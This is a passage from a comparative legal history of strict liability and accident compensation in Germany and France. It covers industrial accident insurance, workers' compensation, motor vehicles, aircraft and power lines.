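The Act did allow surcharges and discounts for individual firms, and private insurers had already based premiums on firms' accident records in the 1870s. But the associations hardly ever used this power. One board explained in 1914 that discounts would bring a flood of applications and leave everyone dissatisfied. The member firms also elected the associations' officials, who therefore had little to gain from telling some firms that they were dangerous.

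The Imperial Insurance Office responded by pressing for more classes. In 1900 the smelting association refused its request for 26 classes and accepted seven, but it adopted 33 in 1910. The Office also urged the associations to rely more on safety rules, which they could enforce with inspectors and fines. Many of the rules were simple. In 1890 the Office reported that 731 workers had been caught in the gears of machines, most of them uncovered. Spending on rules and inspection nearly doubled as a share of contributions between 1900 and 1914, although the fines remained trivial for the average firm.

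### What happened to the accident rate

Guinnane and Streb collected the yearly reports of all the industrial accident associations from 1885 to 1914. By 1914 there were 9.7 accidents per thousand insured workers, more than double the rate at the start. The rate in construction was 18.1. Judging by these numbers, the scheme did not make work safer.

However, the total combines very different trends. Fatal accidents fell slowly, with roughly one fewer death a year per 10,000 workers by the end of the period. Serious non-fatal accidents, which left a lasting disability, fell by about half from the mid-1890s to 1914. Minor accidents rose steadily and pushed up the total.

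There are good reasons to distrust the figures for minor accidents. Deaths are hard to hide, and a worker whose employer played down a serious injury could go to arbitration, but a bruise might be reported and compensated in one year and ignored in another. Some of the increase in minor accidents may also reflect better safety, if a machine guard turned what would have been a lost hand into a cut. When serious accidents in an association fell by 10 per cent, minor ones tended to rise by about 4.5 per cent, which fits this explanation but would also fit some serious accidents being relabelled as minor. Guinnane and Streb therefore put more weight on deaths and serious injuries. They also checked whether the rise came from the growth of dangerous industries, and found that holding the associations at their relative sizes of 1886 made little difference.

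To test whether the associations' policies affected accident rates, the study compared changes in those rates with changes in the number of risk classes, the gap between the highest and lowest risk figures, and spending on inspectors. But an association might adopt stricter policies because its accident record was worsening, which would make the policies look ineffective. The study tried to correct for this by predicting each association's policies from information about the previous tariff period, such as the number of old accidents for which it was still paying.

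On these estimates, increasing the number of risk classes by 10 per cent reduced fatal accidents by 7.9 per cent and serious ones by 12.2 per cent. Spending 10 per cent more on enforcement reduced fatal accidents by 1.5 per cent and serious ones by 1.8 per cent. The gap between the highest and lowest figures had no clear effect, and none of the policies had a measurable effect on accidents overall.

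The enforcement result is more reliable than the one for risk classes because it also appears in the simpler year-by-year comparison, where the number of classes shows no clear effect. Guinnane and Streb say that their predictors of the number of classes are probably weak. The method also assumes that old accidents affect later accident rates only through the association's policies, which is doubtful if dangerous machines stay in use for decades. The large figures for risk classes therefore suggest that finer premiums probably helped, but they don't reliably measure how much.

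The data also cannot show whether Germany would have had fewer accidents without the scheme, because they begin only when the scheme does. They do support the narrower conclusion that the scheme compensated victims well but let firms pay little for the accidents they caused. Safety improved where the associations countered this with inspectors and perhaps with more finely graded premiums.

### The road to the French law of 1898

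In France, too, an injured worker had to prove the employer's fault. In 1880 Martin Nadaud, a deputy who had been a stonemason, introduced a bill that would have made employers liable for accidents at work unless they proved that the victim was at fault. Parliament did not pass a law on such accidents until 1898.

During the debates, the idea of *risque professionnel*, or occupational risk, gradually displaced the question of who was to blame. Moses (2019) explains in *Workplace Accidents, Occupational Illness and the Long Road to Workers' Compensation* that doctors, engineers and factory inspectors had noticed that particular jobs produced particular accidents at fairly predictable rates. If accidents were a regular part of an industry, the employer who profited from it could be expected to pay for them and could insure against them. Deputies and senators still had to agree on which industries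 to include and whether to make insurance compulsory, and the Senate in particular opposed compulsion.

A steam engine exploded on a tugboat and killed a mechanic named Teffaine. The cause was a defective weld that the tug's owner could not have noticed. While parliament was still debating, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled on 16 June 1896 that the owner was liable under Article 1384, which covers damage done by things in one's keeping. He could not escape liability by proving that the builder was at fault or that the defect was hidden.

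The Teffaine judgment was worse for employers than the bills before parliament, because they now risked paying full damages without having done anything wrong and could not know how far the courts would go. A statute with fixed, limited payments offered them protection. The law followed on 9 April 1898, less than two years after the judgment, and Teffaine may well have made employers and senators more willing to accept it. It can't have been the only cause, since sixteen years of work on the bills had already settled much of the content. The judgment also concerned a defective machine, and left it unclear whether a worker could recover damages after an accident with a sound one.

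German employers never faced this kind of pressure, because their courts did not create strict liability on their own. They were moved instead by dissatisfaction with lawsuits under § 2 and by the government's determination to legislate.

### Certain payment instead of full damages

The French law gave workers a fixed part of their lost wages for any accident arising from or during work. A permanently and totally disabled worker received two thirds of his annual wage, as in Germany. For permanent partial disability, the pension was half the wages lost, so a worker who had lost half his earning capacity received a quarter of his old wage in France and a third in Germany. A temporarily disabled worker received half his daily wage, starting on the fifth day. The law paid nothing for pain, and only a quarter of any earnings above 2,400 francs a year counted toward compensation.

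Workers could no longer sue their employer under the civil code, though they could still sue outsiders who had caused the accident. In Germany a grossly careless employer might have to repay the association, whereas in France a court could increase the worker's pension, up to the full amount of the lost wages, if the employer's fault was "inexcusable". The court could also reduce the pension if the worker's fault was inexcusable, and a worker who caused the accident intentionally got nothing.

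A simple example shows why both sides could accept such an exchange. Suppose a worker lost annual wages of 1,200 francs, and only one in three workers in his position could prove fault. Under the old law, he would receive either 1,200 francs a year or nothing, an average of 400. The statute gave him 800 for certain. The employer paid twice as much on average, but could predict the cost and avoided legal fees and very large awards. Workers with unusually strong cases lost by the exchange, as did those who valued full compensation for pain or disfigurement.

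Because payments are limited, a firm may have to pay only 800 francs for a loss of 1,200, which gives it too little reason to prevent the loss even if it bears the whole 800 itself. The worker bears the remaining 400 and so has a reason to be careful, but usually can't redesign the machine. Moses observes that employers generally preferred compensation laws to safety rules, since paying for lost wages did not interfere with how they ran the workplace. By 1918 more than seventy countries and federal states had passed laws on workplace accident compensation or insurance.

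### Which French firms had to pay

The law covered the building industry, factories and workshops, transport, loading and unloading, public warehouses, mines and quarries. It also covered any business, or part of one, that made or used explosives or that used a machine driven by something other than people or animals. This last test resembled the German one and allowed the law to reach new industries without an amendment. Workers must have found the resulting distinction hard to understand, since a carpenter whose employer had a steam saw could claim when one in a similar shop with hand tools might not.

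Farming was the most contentious case. Small farmers were numerous, and many worked alongside relatives and neighbours, so a duty to pay pensions could have ruined them. But a steam threshing machine met the engine test wherever it stood. A further law of 30 June 1899 settled the matter by covering farm accidents with engine-driven machines and making the person who operated the engine liable. If a contractor brought a thresher to a farm, the contractor paid for any accident, not the farmer. The victim did not have to be an employee, so a neighbour helping with the machine could claim too. Other farm accidents stayed outside the law until 1922, so until then a man who fell from a hay cart still had to prove fault, however serious his injury.

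Germany had included farming in 1886, with far less concern about engines. Its mutual associations made this easier, because no farmer had to pay a pension alone.

### A guarantee fund instead of compulsory insurance

In France each employer personally owed the compensation for accidents in his own business. He could insure with a private company, join a mutual association or carry the risk himself. The fixed benefits resembled Germany's, but because the individual employer owed them, the law was structured more like strict liability with a set scale of payments.

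This meant that an uninsured employer could go bankrupt and a disabled worker could lose a lifelong pension. Parliament therefore set up a guarantee fund, managed by the national old-age pension fund. If neither the employer nor an insurer paid a pension that was due, the guarantee fund paid the worker and then tried to recover the money. A small surcharge on the business tax of firms covered by the law and a separate levy on mines financed the guarantee fund.

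The fund protected workers without compulsory insurance, which had been the main obstacle in the Senate. It also avoided part of the German problem, because careful firms had to help pay the debts of insolvent ones but didn't have to share the cost of every accident in their industry. A large company that carried its own risk saved the whole pension whenever it prevented a disabling accident. An insured firm's incentive to prevent accidents depended on whether its insurer adjusted premiums to its record. The arrangement lasted until 1946, when France moved accidents at work into its public social security system.

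## Motor cars: the German Act of 1909 and the French law of 1985

Unlike railways and factories, which companies owned, the first motor cars belonged to private people, most of them rich. Germany's first official count, in 1907, found about 10,000 cars and 15,000 motorcycles, according to Brüggemeier. *Polizei und Automobilverkehr in Kaiserreich und Weimarer Republik* (Fraunholz 2003) describes the buyers as mainly noblemen and wealthy sportsmen who also valued the car as a mark of distinction. In 1914 there was still one motor vehicle for every 698 inhabitants.

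Motor vehicles were few but injured many people. A British MP put the number injured in Germany in 1907 at 2,400 (Hansard, 1908). If he was right, that was about one person for every ten vehicles. The danger was concentrated in the cities. On 1 January 1910 the city of Berlin had 3,437 motor vehicles, while the whole province of East Prussia had 488 (*Die Zählung der Kraftfahrzeuge im Deutschen Reiche am 1. Januar 1910*, Vierteljahrshefte zur Statistik des Deutschen Reichs, 1910). Fraunholz reports that before the First World War up to 90% of vehicles registered in Berlin were involved in an accident each year.

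Country people complained that cars frightened horses, covered crops and passers-by in dust, and wore out roads that the villages had to repair. Some villagers threw stones or built barricades. Many drivers fled after accidents, and even in 1912–13 drivers fled or tried to flee after one accident in fifteen. The motoring press replied that drivers fled because the crowd would otherwise beat them.

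### Where the civil code failed

Driving errors or excessive speed caused about two thirds of the accidents. So in most cases somebody was at fault, and the ordinary fault rule should have given the victim a claim.

Many car owners employed a chauffeur, and under the German Civil Code an employer could escape liability for an employee's carelessness by proving that he had chosen and supervised the man properly. The victim was then left with a claim against the chauffeur, who seldom had the money to pay it. According to an old motor magazine reproduced by Zwischengas, a classic-car website, such proof still freed the owner from liability under the code, but not under the new Act of 1909.

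Strict liability for cars covered accidents that nobody could have prevented, and it gave the victims of careless chauffeurs a defendant who could pay. The second effect was probably more important in practice, because so many accidents came from bad driving.

### From the first bill to the Act

German lawyers debated liability for cars at their national congress in 1902, and in 1906 the government introduced a first bill, which dealt only with liability. The index to the parliamentary record, in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Kraftfahrzeuge*, shows that the Reichstag sent the bill to a committee of 14 members, which never finished its work. The Social Democrats proposed their own bill, which covered the owners of both cars and railways.

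The next Reichstag continued to press for legislation. In 1907, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Kraftfahrzeuge*, it adopted a resolution asking for a law that would make operators liable unless they proved force majeure or the victim's own fault, the two defences in the railway Act of 1871. The Reichstag later passed a motion by the deputy Gröber that repeated the request and also called for driving tests, heavier penalties for repeat offenders and the power to withdraw a licence throughout the Empire.

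The government's second bill, of 1908, combined liability with traffic regulation. Von Gadow's *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung* (2002) places a counter-draft between the two government drafts. The committee on the second bill had much better information than the drafters of 1838. Its report included accident and vehicle statistics, the Imperial Court's rulings on car accidents under the civil code, and the court's main decisions on the railway Act. By then, German judges had been applying strict liability to railways for 70 years.

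Austria and Belgium were working on the same problem. Austria passed its liability Act on 9 August 1908, and deputies in Berlin discussed the Austrian rules during the first reading of the German bill. According to Fahrtraum, an Austrian motor museum, drivers as well as owners became liable for damage caused by the vehicle, even when a horse had merely shied at it. The Belgian Senate worked on a car accident law from 1905 to 1909. Weber, in *La machine se paie*, finds it curious that the senators did not directly try to prevent accidents, or even to deter them with penalties. The Reichstag, by contrast, put policing and compensation into one Act.

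Fraunholz describes the automobile clubs as an effective lobby for motorists, and the Reichstag discussed the Imperial Automobile Club's position on the bill. Speakers repeatedly worried that liability would hurt an industry already in difficulty. At a meeting in the Imperial Office of the Interior in 1908, 15 of 35 manufacturers blamed the industry's crisis on strict police rules and high fines. The Prussian ministries responded in July 1909 by telling the police to stop timing cars from hiding places.

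The Reichstag passed the Act unanimously, and it became law on 3 May 1909. Its concessions to motorists help explain the unanimous vote. The Reichstag had twice asked that motorists have the same defences as railways, but the Act gave them a wider defence, exempted slow vehicles and capped damages.

### Who was liable, and to whom

Section 7 of the 1909 Act made the keeper liable if someone was killed or injured, or property was damaged, "in the operation" of the car. Brüggemeier regards this as the start of modern strict liability in Germany, because liability no longer depended on a contract of carriage or on presumed fault. The provision protected people outside the car, above all pedestrians.

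The Act did not define the keeper. According to von Gadow, the Imperial Court worked out a formula between late 1911 and mid-1913, based on who used the car for their own account and who had control over it. Ownership alone was not decisive, so judges had to decide who kept a car that its owner had lent, sold or left at a garage. Anyone who took the car without the keeper's knowledge or consent was liable in the keeper's place. After an amendment in 1923, a keeper whose carelessness had made the unauthorised use possible remained liable too.

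A driver who was not the keeper was better off than in Austria, because he could escape liability by disproving his fault.

§ 8 excluded passengers, people working on the vehicle and goods it carried. The reasoning was that passengers could rely on their contract and employees on accident insurance, but a friend whom the keeper took for a drive had neither.

§ 8 also exempted vehicles that could not exceed 20 km/h. Commercial Motor's *From Our Berlin Correspondent* quotes the original wording, which required an official certificate that the vehicle could go no faster. The deputies had discussed special treatment for slow lorries, motor buses and people with small cars. A heavy lorry at 20 km/h could kill a pedestrian, so the exemption probably reflected concern for commercial users as much as any estimate of the danger.

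If the victim had also been careless, § 9 reduced the damages in proportion, whereas under the original railway rule any fault by the victim defeated the claim. Sections 10 and 11 covered losses such as medical costs, lost earnings and the support that a dead victim's family would have received, but not pain and suffering.

### The unavoidable event

The keeper could escape liability by proving that an unavoidable event had caused the accident. The Act gave as examples the conduct of the victim, an outsider or an animal, provided that the keeper and the driver had both taken all the care the circumstances required. The defence was never available if a fault in the vehicle or the failure of one of its parts caused the accident, so a keeper whose brakes failed had to pay even if a mechanic had recently checked them.

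The Act therefore imposed stricter liability for failures of the vehicle than for the way it was driven. For most collisions it worked like a fault rule with the burden of proof on the keeper. The standard of care was very demanding, because German courts compared the driver with an exceptionally capable one.

Zwischengas' *Are "Autlers" superhumans?* (2012) reproduces a report of a case in which a horse shied at a car on the road between Landshut and Freising and bolted. The carriage overturned, and a woman fractured her skull and died. The Imperial Court held that police regulations set only the minimum of care and that drivers could have to do more than follow them. Motorists thus lacked the certainty that Frantz had expected regulations to give the railways.

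The defence also produced much litigation, and it brought back much of the argument about fault that the liability rule was meant to spare victims. Von Gadow spends almost ninety pages on the Imperial Court's decisions about the defence, which cover pedestrians, cyclists, animals, trams, overtaking and rights of way.

### The first caps

§ 12 set the first caps in German strict liability. For one person killed or injured, the keeper owed at most 50,000 marks as a lump sum or 3,000 marks a year as a pension. For several victims of the same accident, the total limits were 150,000 marks or 9,000 marks a year. The limit for property damage was 10,000 marks.

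An industrial worker earned roughly 1,000 marks a year at the time, so the limit of 3,000 marks a year for one person mattered mainly to well-off victims. A doctor who had earned 10,000 marks and could never work again would lose at least 7,000 marks a year. The limit on the total for one accident could affect anyone. If a car drove into a crowd and disabled twelve workers for life, they would together lose 12,000 marks a year, but the limit of 9,000 would leave each with 750 instead of 1,000. This was still slightly more than the two thirds of earnings that the accident insurance scheme paid.

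The caps did not apply to fault claims under the civil code. In one of the motor magazine's examples, the keeper would have to pay only 10,000 marks in damages and 3,000 marks a year, and the court would reject the rest of the claim against him, including the part for pain and suffering. The chauffeur, who was at fault, would owe the full amount, even though the keeper was the one with the money.

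### Did caps keep insurance affordable?

Brüggemeier explains that the caps were meant to hold down rising liability insurance premiums so that motorists could afford cover. Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer covers 1,000 cars whose ordinary accidents cost 200,000 marks a year, and that one disaster every ten years costs another 1,000,000.

| | Without a cap | With a cap of 150,000 marks per accident |
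|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost per car | 300 marks | 215 marks |
| Payments in a year with a disaster | 1,200,000 marks | 350,000 marks |

The average cost falls by a little over a quarter, while the cost of the worst year falls by about 70 per cent. The second effect matters more for a young insurance market. An insurer with little experience of cars can't tell whether disasters happen every ten years or every three, and it must hold enough money to survive one. With a cap, the insurer knows the most that one accident can cost, and may therefore offer a moderately priced policy where it would otherwise offer none.

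The argument also explains why the railway Act of 1871 did not need liability caps. A railway company had large assets and could average its losses over many accidents, whereas a private motorist might have only one serious accident in his lifetime, which could ruin him.

But the victims of a disaster bear the 850,000 marks that the insurer saves, unless they can prove fault. Where insurance is voluntary, a cap can still help victims as a group, because a lower premium leads more drivers to buy insurance. How much it helps depends on how many drivers would otherwise have gone uninsured. That number may have been small in 1909, when motorists could afford a car and often a chauffeur.

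The argument is also weakened because fault claims under the civil code had no cap. A policy that also covered them exposed the insurer to unlimited damages whenever the driver had been careless, and most accidents involved careless driving. The caps of 1909 applied only to the new liability the Act created, so they could not make the whole cost of insuring a car predictable.

### Thirty years without compulsory cover

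Legislators saw from the beginning that some drivers would be unable to pay damages. Before the 1907 resolution, the deputy von Maltzan had proposed a compulsory association of motorists to protect the public against such drivers. The model was evidently the employers' *Berufsgenossenschaften*.

In 1909 the Reichstag adopted a resolution asking the government for a bill to set up such an association, which would owe the compensation to victims. It rejected a Social Democratic insurance amendment to the Act. The government did not deliver the bill, and for three decades victims could recover from a strictly liable keeper only what the keeper's assets or voluntary insurance would cover.

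The lack of compulsory insurance mattered less while cars belonged to the rich, but by 1932 Germany had one motor vehicle for every 42 inhabitants. Parliament and the transport ministry had discussed compulsory insurance again in the 1920s, while Scandinavia, Britain and other countries introduced it. From 1935 a committee of the Academy for German Law compared it with a national fund for traffic accidents. Germany then annexed Austria, which already required insurance, and the ministries had to bring the two systems into line. Germany passed its own compulsory insurance law in November 1939.

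The delay in making insurance compulsory suggests that strict liability was politically easier to impose. Compulsory insurance makes every motorist pay a premium each year, while strict liability makes them pay only after an accident. Insurance was more valuable than strict liability to victims of drivers who could not afford to pay damages.

### How the boundaries moved

German law later narrowed or removed most of the concessions of 1909. An amendment of 1939 extended strict liability to passengers who paid a public carrier, and one of 1957 extended it to all paying passengers. Since 2002 the keeper has been strictly liable to people who travel free, as well as to pedestrians. Goods in the car are still excluded unless a passenger is wearing or carrying them, according to the official translation of the present Act at juris. A commercial carrier cannot contract out of its liability for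 the death or injury of paying passengers, so it cannot use the kind of waiver that weakened the Prussian railway law.

The 2002 reform also replaced the defence of unavoidable event with the narrower one of force majeure. The keeper must now pay even when a child runs in front of a carefully driven car. The government argued that the wider defence was foreign to German strict liability. Brüggemeier calls this astonishing, given that the defence had been in the law for nearly a hundred years, and the argument does sound more like a tidying of doctrine than an account of who was bearing which losses. The old defence still applies between motorists, who are less exposed than pedestrians. The reform also extended strict liability to pain and suffering.

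The exemption for slow vehicles lasted longer. A bill that the Bundestag printed in the late 1970s would have removed it, with no significant extra cost expected for public budgets or private parties, but the exemption stayed. It became more important in 2019, when Germany allowed electric scooters with a top speed of 20 km/h on its roads. The scooters had to be insured, but a pedestrian hit by one had to prove that the rider was at fault. In 2025 the Federal Ministry of Justice proposed to make the keepers of e-scooters strictly liable and to presume the rider's fault. The drafters of the 1909 Act had used speed as a measure of danger, which worked less well for a light vehicle that people ride in large numbers among pedestrians.

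The caps have risen many times, as fixed sums must to keep up with inflation. The ordinary limits are now 5 million euros per accident for death and injury and 1 million for property damage. In 2017 the legislature doubled them, to 10 million and 2 million, for accidents caused while an automated driving function is in use.

The higher limits make sense because automation can leave the victim without a fault claim against the driver. After an ordinary crash, the victim can usually bring that claim, which has no cap, as well as the capped claim against the keeper. If the software was driving and the human used it properly, there may be no fault to prove. The victim then has only the capped claim, unless they can show a defect and sue the manufacturer.

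A further Act in 2021 allowed driverless cars in approved areas. It requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely, and the keeper's insurance must also cover this person. The basic rule of 1909 needed no change for either reform because it had always made the car's keeper liable, regardless of who or what was driving.

### France: strict liability from one sentence

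The motor car first boomed in France, as Brüggemeier notes, yet France had no special liability statute for road accidents until 1985. The number of cars alone therefore does not explain why Germany legislated so early.

French courts could instead use the sentence in Article 1384 about things in one's keeping, which they had already applied in the Teffaine case. It was doubtful whether that sentence also covered a vehicle with a driver, since one could argue that the driver had caused the damage, in which case the victim had to prove fault.

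The case of Lise Jand'heur, a girl hit by a delivery truck in Belfort in 1925, settled whether Article 1384 applied to a vehicle that someone was driving. Two courts of appeal refused to apply it because the truck had a driver. The Cour de cassation overruled the first in 1927 and the second, with its chambers sitting jointly, on 13 February 1930. It held that the article applied whether or not someone was guiding the thing, and whether or not the thing was defective. The keeper could escape liability only by proving force majeure or another external cause for which he was not responsible. Proving that he had been careful, or that the cause was unknown, was not enough.

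French victims waited 21 years longer than German ones for a secure rule, but the rule they got was better because it had no cap, covered every kind of loss and gave the keeper a narrower defence than Germany's "unavoidable event" defence.

French courts normally reduced the damages of a careless victim, such as a pedestrian who had crossed without looking, which left each such case open to dispute. In its Desmares judgment of 1982, the Cour de cassation abruptly ended this practice, holding that the victim's conduct would not reduce the keeper's liability unless it amounted to force majeure. The ruling applied to things of every kind, and it put pressure on parliament to settle the question for traffic accidents.

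The law of 5 July 1985, named after the justice minister Robert Badinter, applies whenever a motor vehicle is "involved" in a traffic accident, which is easier to show than that it caused the accident. It works as follows:

- Force majeure and the act of a third party are no defence.
- Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full for personal injury, unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident.
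- Victims under 16 or over 70, and severely disabled people, recover even then, unless they deliberately sought the harm.
- Drivers are treated less well, and their own fault can reduce or defeat their claim.
- The insurer must make an injured victim an offer within eight months of the accident.

### What a statute could add

By 1930 French judges had created strict liability for cars without parliament, a step that German judges would not take. But a judge who can decide that a keeper must pay can hardly set a maximum of 50,000 marks or start special protection at the age of 70. Nor can a court order millions of motorists to buy insurance. France needed legislation to set up a guarantee fund for the victims of uninsured drivers in 1951 and to make insurance compulsory in 1958. The eight-month deadline also required legislation.

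In *General introduction*, the opening chapter of a comparative history of traffic liability, Ernst argues that countries with quite different liability rules ended up with remarkably similar systems, in which insurers settle claims by standard procedures. He attributes this mainly to the number of accidents, which was too large for the courts to handle one by one. On this account, the best argument for strict liability is that it makes claims easier to settle by removing the question of fault, which is disputed in almost every case.

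This explains the later history well, including compulsory insurance in 1939 and the settlement rules of 1985, but it fits the 1909 Act badly. Cars then injured some 2,400 people a year in Germany, a number the courts could have managed. The Reichstag acted because the public was angry at rich motorists and because victims often had nobody worth suing.

Ernst also notes that proposals to replace liability for road accidents with no-fault insurance appeared in France in 1930, in Germany in 1935 and in Sweden in 1938. Of the countries he compares, only Sweden did so, in 1975. The others kept the motorist liable and built the insurance system around that liability, even though the motorist now rarely has to deal with the victim.

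Judge-made liability had a lasting advantage over the German statute because it covered new machines without any amendment to a list. When electric scooters appeared on French streets, their keepers were already liable without fault, while keepers in Germany were still protected by an exemption for slow vehicles written with the lorries of 1909 in mind.

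## Aircraft, electricity and steamships: hazards covered early, late or never

Germany introduced no-fault liability for cars once they were injuring thousands of people a year. It did so for aircraft before mass aviation existed and for power lines only after decades of use, and it never did so for steamships. All three could kill bystanders without anyone being at fault, so danger alone cannot explain the difference.

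### The airship case and the bill of 1914

The spectator injured by an airship's anchor chain lost his case in the Imperial Court on 11 January 1912. According to the summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, the airship had made a forced landing before an exceptional storm blew it away. The court held that the defendant had a duty to take particular care, but it found no negligence in the flight, the preparations, the anchoring or the cordon.

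The refusal to apply other liability statutes by analogy probably did not change the outcome, because the court regarded the storm as force majeure, a defence that would also have released a railway company. Strict liability could have helped the spectator only under a statute without that defence.

The index in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Luftschiffahrt, Flugwesen* shows that Reichstag deputies were discussing strict liability and compulsory insurance for aviators before the First World War. In 1914 the government introduced an air traffic bill that included strict liability. At the first reading, deputies debated compulsory insurance, a compulsory association like the one proposed for motorists, and the damage that emergency landings did to farms. The bill went to committee, but the outbreak of war prevented its passage, according to Frost (1980).

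The early date of the German aviation statute is less surprising given that its drafters could copy the motor car Act of 1909 and the government had already accepted the principle of no-fault liability before the war.

### The Act of 1922

The Air Traffic Act of 1 August 1922 made an aircraft's operator liable if an accident in its operation killed or injured someone or damaged property. The Act allowed no defence of force majeure, so the spectator of 1912 would probably have won. In *Luftfahrzeughalterhaftung* (2016), Germany's Federal Court of Justice described the rule in its present form as the strictest form of strict liability in German law.

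The Act also capped liability. Grossman's *Aerial Traffic*, a newspaper article reprinted in June 1923, gave the limits as 2.5 million marks for death or injury and 500,000 marks for property. As under the 1909 Act, victims who could prove fault could claim more. Operators had to buy liability insurance or deposit money or securities with the authorities. By November 1923, after hyperinflation, a US dollar cost about 4.2 trillion marks, so 2.5 million marks was worth far less than a cent.

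Insurance was not compulsory for motorists until 1939, but aviators had to have it from the start. One likely reason is that the aviation requirement was easy to enforce, since aircraft and pilots already needed official licences. Grossman reports that a pilot could not get a certificate without meeting the insurance rules.

Other countries also legislated early. *Liability of the operators and owners of aircraft for damage* (Mauritz, 2003) draws on a 1934 survey of aviation laws in 21 countries. Most of these laws imposed liability without fault for damage on the ground and generally allowed only one defence, the victim's own carelessness. Germany's was the only one that capped liability, and one of seven that required insurance or another guarantee. Most legislatures were therefore willing to impose unlimited liability on a young industry. Where the law did not require insurance or a guarantee,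 though, a victim could recover from a small operator only as much as the operator owned.

Mauritz explains that "accident" in the German Act means a sudden external event, so the Act does not cover the gradual nuisance of ordinary overflight. German courts nevertheless applied the Act to harm from low-flying aircraft, including in a 1938 case about silver foxes that Brüggemeier cites.

### People on the ground

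The usual argument for strict liability to people on the ground is that they neither chose the risk nor profited from the flight. Some of them do benefit from aviation, for example as airport workers or frequent flyers, but applying a different rule to each victim would be impractical.

A second argument is that fault is hard to prove. A crash often destroys the aircraft, and the victim on the ground knows nothing about its maintenance or pilot. Official investigations can take years, and their purpose is to find causes, not to assign liability.

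The third argument resembles Savigny's case for compensating landowners beside a railway. The 1922 Act took away landowners' right to forbid flights over their property, and strict liability compensated them for this loss. The committee of experts that drafted the 1933 Rome Convention on ground damage used the same argument.

In the United States, courts and legislatures gradually moved back towards negligence as flying came to seem safe. Mauritz considers this a mistake, because people hit by a crash have just as much trouble proving fault when crashes are rare. He is right about compensation, but the economic case for strict liability weakens if careful operation removes nearly all the danger.

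Airlines had some success in limiting this liability, though it remained strict. The drafting committee for the Rome Convention voted 12 to 7 against a cap in 1928, although the International Chamber of Commerce and the airlines' association had supported one. At its next session, the committee accepted a cap after a compromise, and the Swiss delegation pressed for compulsory insurance in return.

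Few countries ratified the convention. Somewhat more ratified its 1952 successor, but the United States, Britain and France did not join, so national law still governs most claims. Max-EuP's *Air Transportation (Third-Party Liability)* (2012) notes that the 1952 convention covers take-off and landing but not taxiing.

Compulsory cover also depends on what insurers are willing to sell. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation insurers used a clause that let them revise their terms at seven days' notice. Mauritz reports that the cover available for war and terrorism fell to 5 per cent of its earlier level.

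### Why German passengers were covered at first

German law did not originally favour people on the ground over passengers. An early draft of the aviation Act excluded anyone who took the risk voluntarily, but the government dropped this exclusion in its second bill, in 1921. The reasoning, which the BGH quotes, was that people who accepted the danger were helping to develop a new means of transport, and that this was in the public interest.

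Here the government used strict liability to encourage a new technology. A nervous passenger is more likely to buy a ticket if an injury will be compensated, so liability can increase demand as well as costs. This argument works only when the potential victims are also the customers, since compensating a farmer whose barn is hit does not increase ticket sales.

A 1943 amendment limited the strict liability to harm to people and things that the aircraft was not carrying. Another excluded student pilots in 1957, when aviation no longer needed this kind of protection from liability, on the ground that they knowingly exposed themselves to the dangers of flying.

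The courts later narrowed the protected group further. In January 2005 a Boeing 747 landed in snow, ran off the end of the runway and destroyed landing instruments belonging to an air traffic control company. The company sued, but the BGH rejected the claim because the company's controller had influenced the landing and the company had deliberately placed the instruments in the danger area. The court held that the strict rule generally protects only people who had no part in operating the aircraft.

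### Passengers under the Warsaw Convention

For international flights, the Warsaw Convention of 1929 replaced national rules on liability to passengers with a more lenient rule. It presumed the airline at fault if an accident killed or injured a passenger, but the airline could escape liability by proving that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. Otherwise it had to pay up to a fixed amount per passenger. The cap did not apply if the passenger or their family proved that the airline's staff had acted intentionally or recklessly.

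Brüggemeier describes this as a compromise between the strict rules of continental countries, including France and Germany, and the supposed needs of a developing industry. In practice the presumption came close to the German rule for cars, whose keepers could escape liability by proving that an unavoidable event caused the accident.

The Warsaw cap did more for airlines than the cap in the 1909 car Act did for motorists, because it applied even when the airline had been negligent. A careless German motorist still faced an unlimited fault claim. Unless somebody had behaved recklessly, an airline's maximum liability to its passengers was the cap multiplied by the number on board, which made the risk much easier to insure.

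This certainty meant that passengers and their families could recover less than they had lost. Under the German Act implementing the convention (published by juris), several claims for the death of one passenger shared a single cap. If the cap were 100,000 marks, for example, a widow who had lost 90,000 marks would receive 60,000, and a child who had lost 60,000 would receive 40,000.

Austrian domestic law had a similar cap and also excluded damages for pain and suffering when the airline was only slightly negligent. The Constitutional Court refused a request from the Innsbruck court of appeal to strike down parts of these rules, in a decision reproduced on the legal website JUSLINE.

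### From a cap to two tiers

The Montreal Convention of 1999 kept a fixed amount per passenger but used it to divide liability into two tiers. Up to that amount, an airline is strictly liable and cannot rely on force majeure. Above it, liability is unlimited, but the airline can escape by proving that it was not at fault or that a third party alone was. The passenger's own carelessness can reduce the damages in both tiers.

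The convention set the threshold at 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account based on several major currencies. If a passenger suffers a loss of 300,000 SDR, the airline pays the full amount unless it can prove it was not at fault, in which case it pays 100,000. Under a Warsaw-style cap of 100,000, the airline would have paid nothing if it proved it was not at fault, and only 100,000 otherwise.

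Under this arrangement, most injured passengers receive quick payment without a dispute about fault, while the airline keeps a defence against the largest claims. The threshold was 113,100 SDR in 2012, and Reuschle's *Unfallbegriff iSv. Art. 17 MUE* gives a later figure of 128,821 SDR.

The reform left some people on the ground worse protected than passengers. The Dutch civil code imposed strict liability for dangerous things but excluded aircraft, because the legislature expected to pass a special statute for them. Mauritz noted in 2003 that strict liability therefore covered a radio-controlled toy plane but not a Boeing 747 that crashed into a block of flats, which fell under the ordinary fault rules. Such a crash killed about 44 people on the ground in Amsterdam in 1992.

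### Electricity

Switzerland passed a statute in 1902 that covered harm from low- and high-tension cables. Germany added electricity and gas lines to its liability Act only in the 1940s. Before that, a passer-by injured by a fallen German power line generally had to prove fault.

Electricity was equally dangerous in both countries, so the level of danger does not explain the delay. Germany's practice of passing a separate statute for each hazard does not explain it either, because Switzerland did the same. Swiss statutes came to cover railways, electricity, aviation, pipelines (1963) and explosives (1977).

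Accident insurance may explain part of the difference. Germany introduced it for industrial workers in 1884, while Switzerland's compulsory scheme began only in 1918. German electrical workers, who were among the people most exposed, therefore had less need for liability claims. But insurance doesn't explain why German bystanders had to wait, since neither country's workplace scheme would have paid a child who touched a fallen wire.

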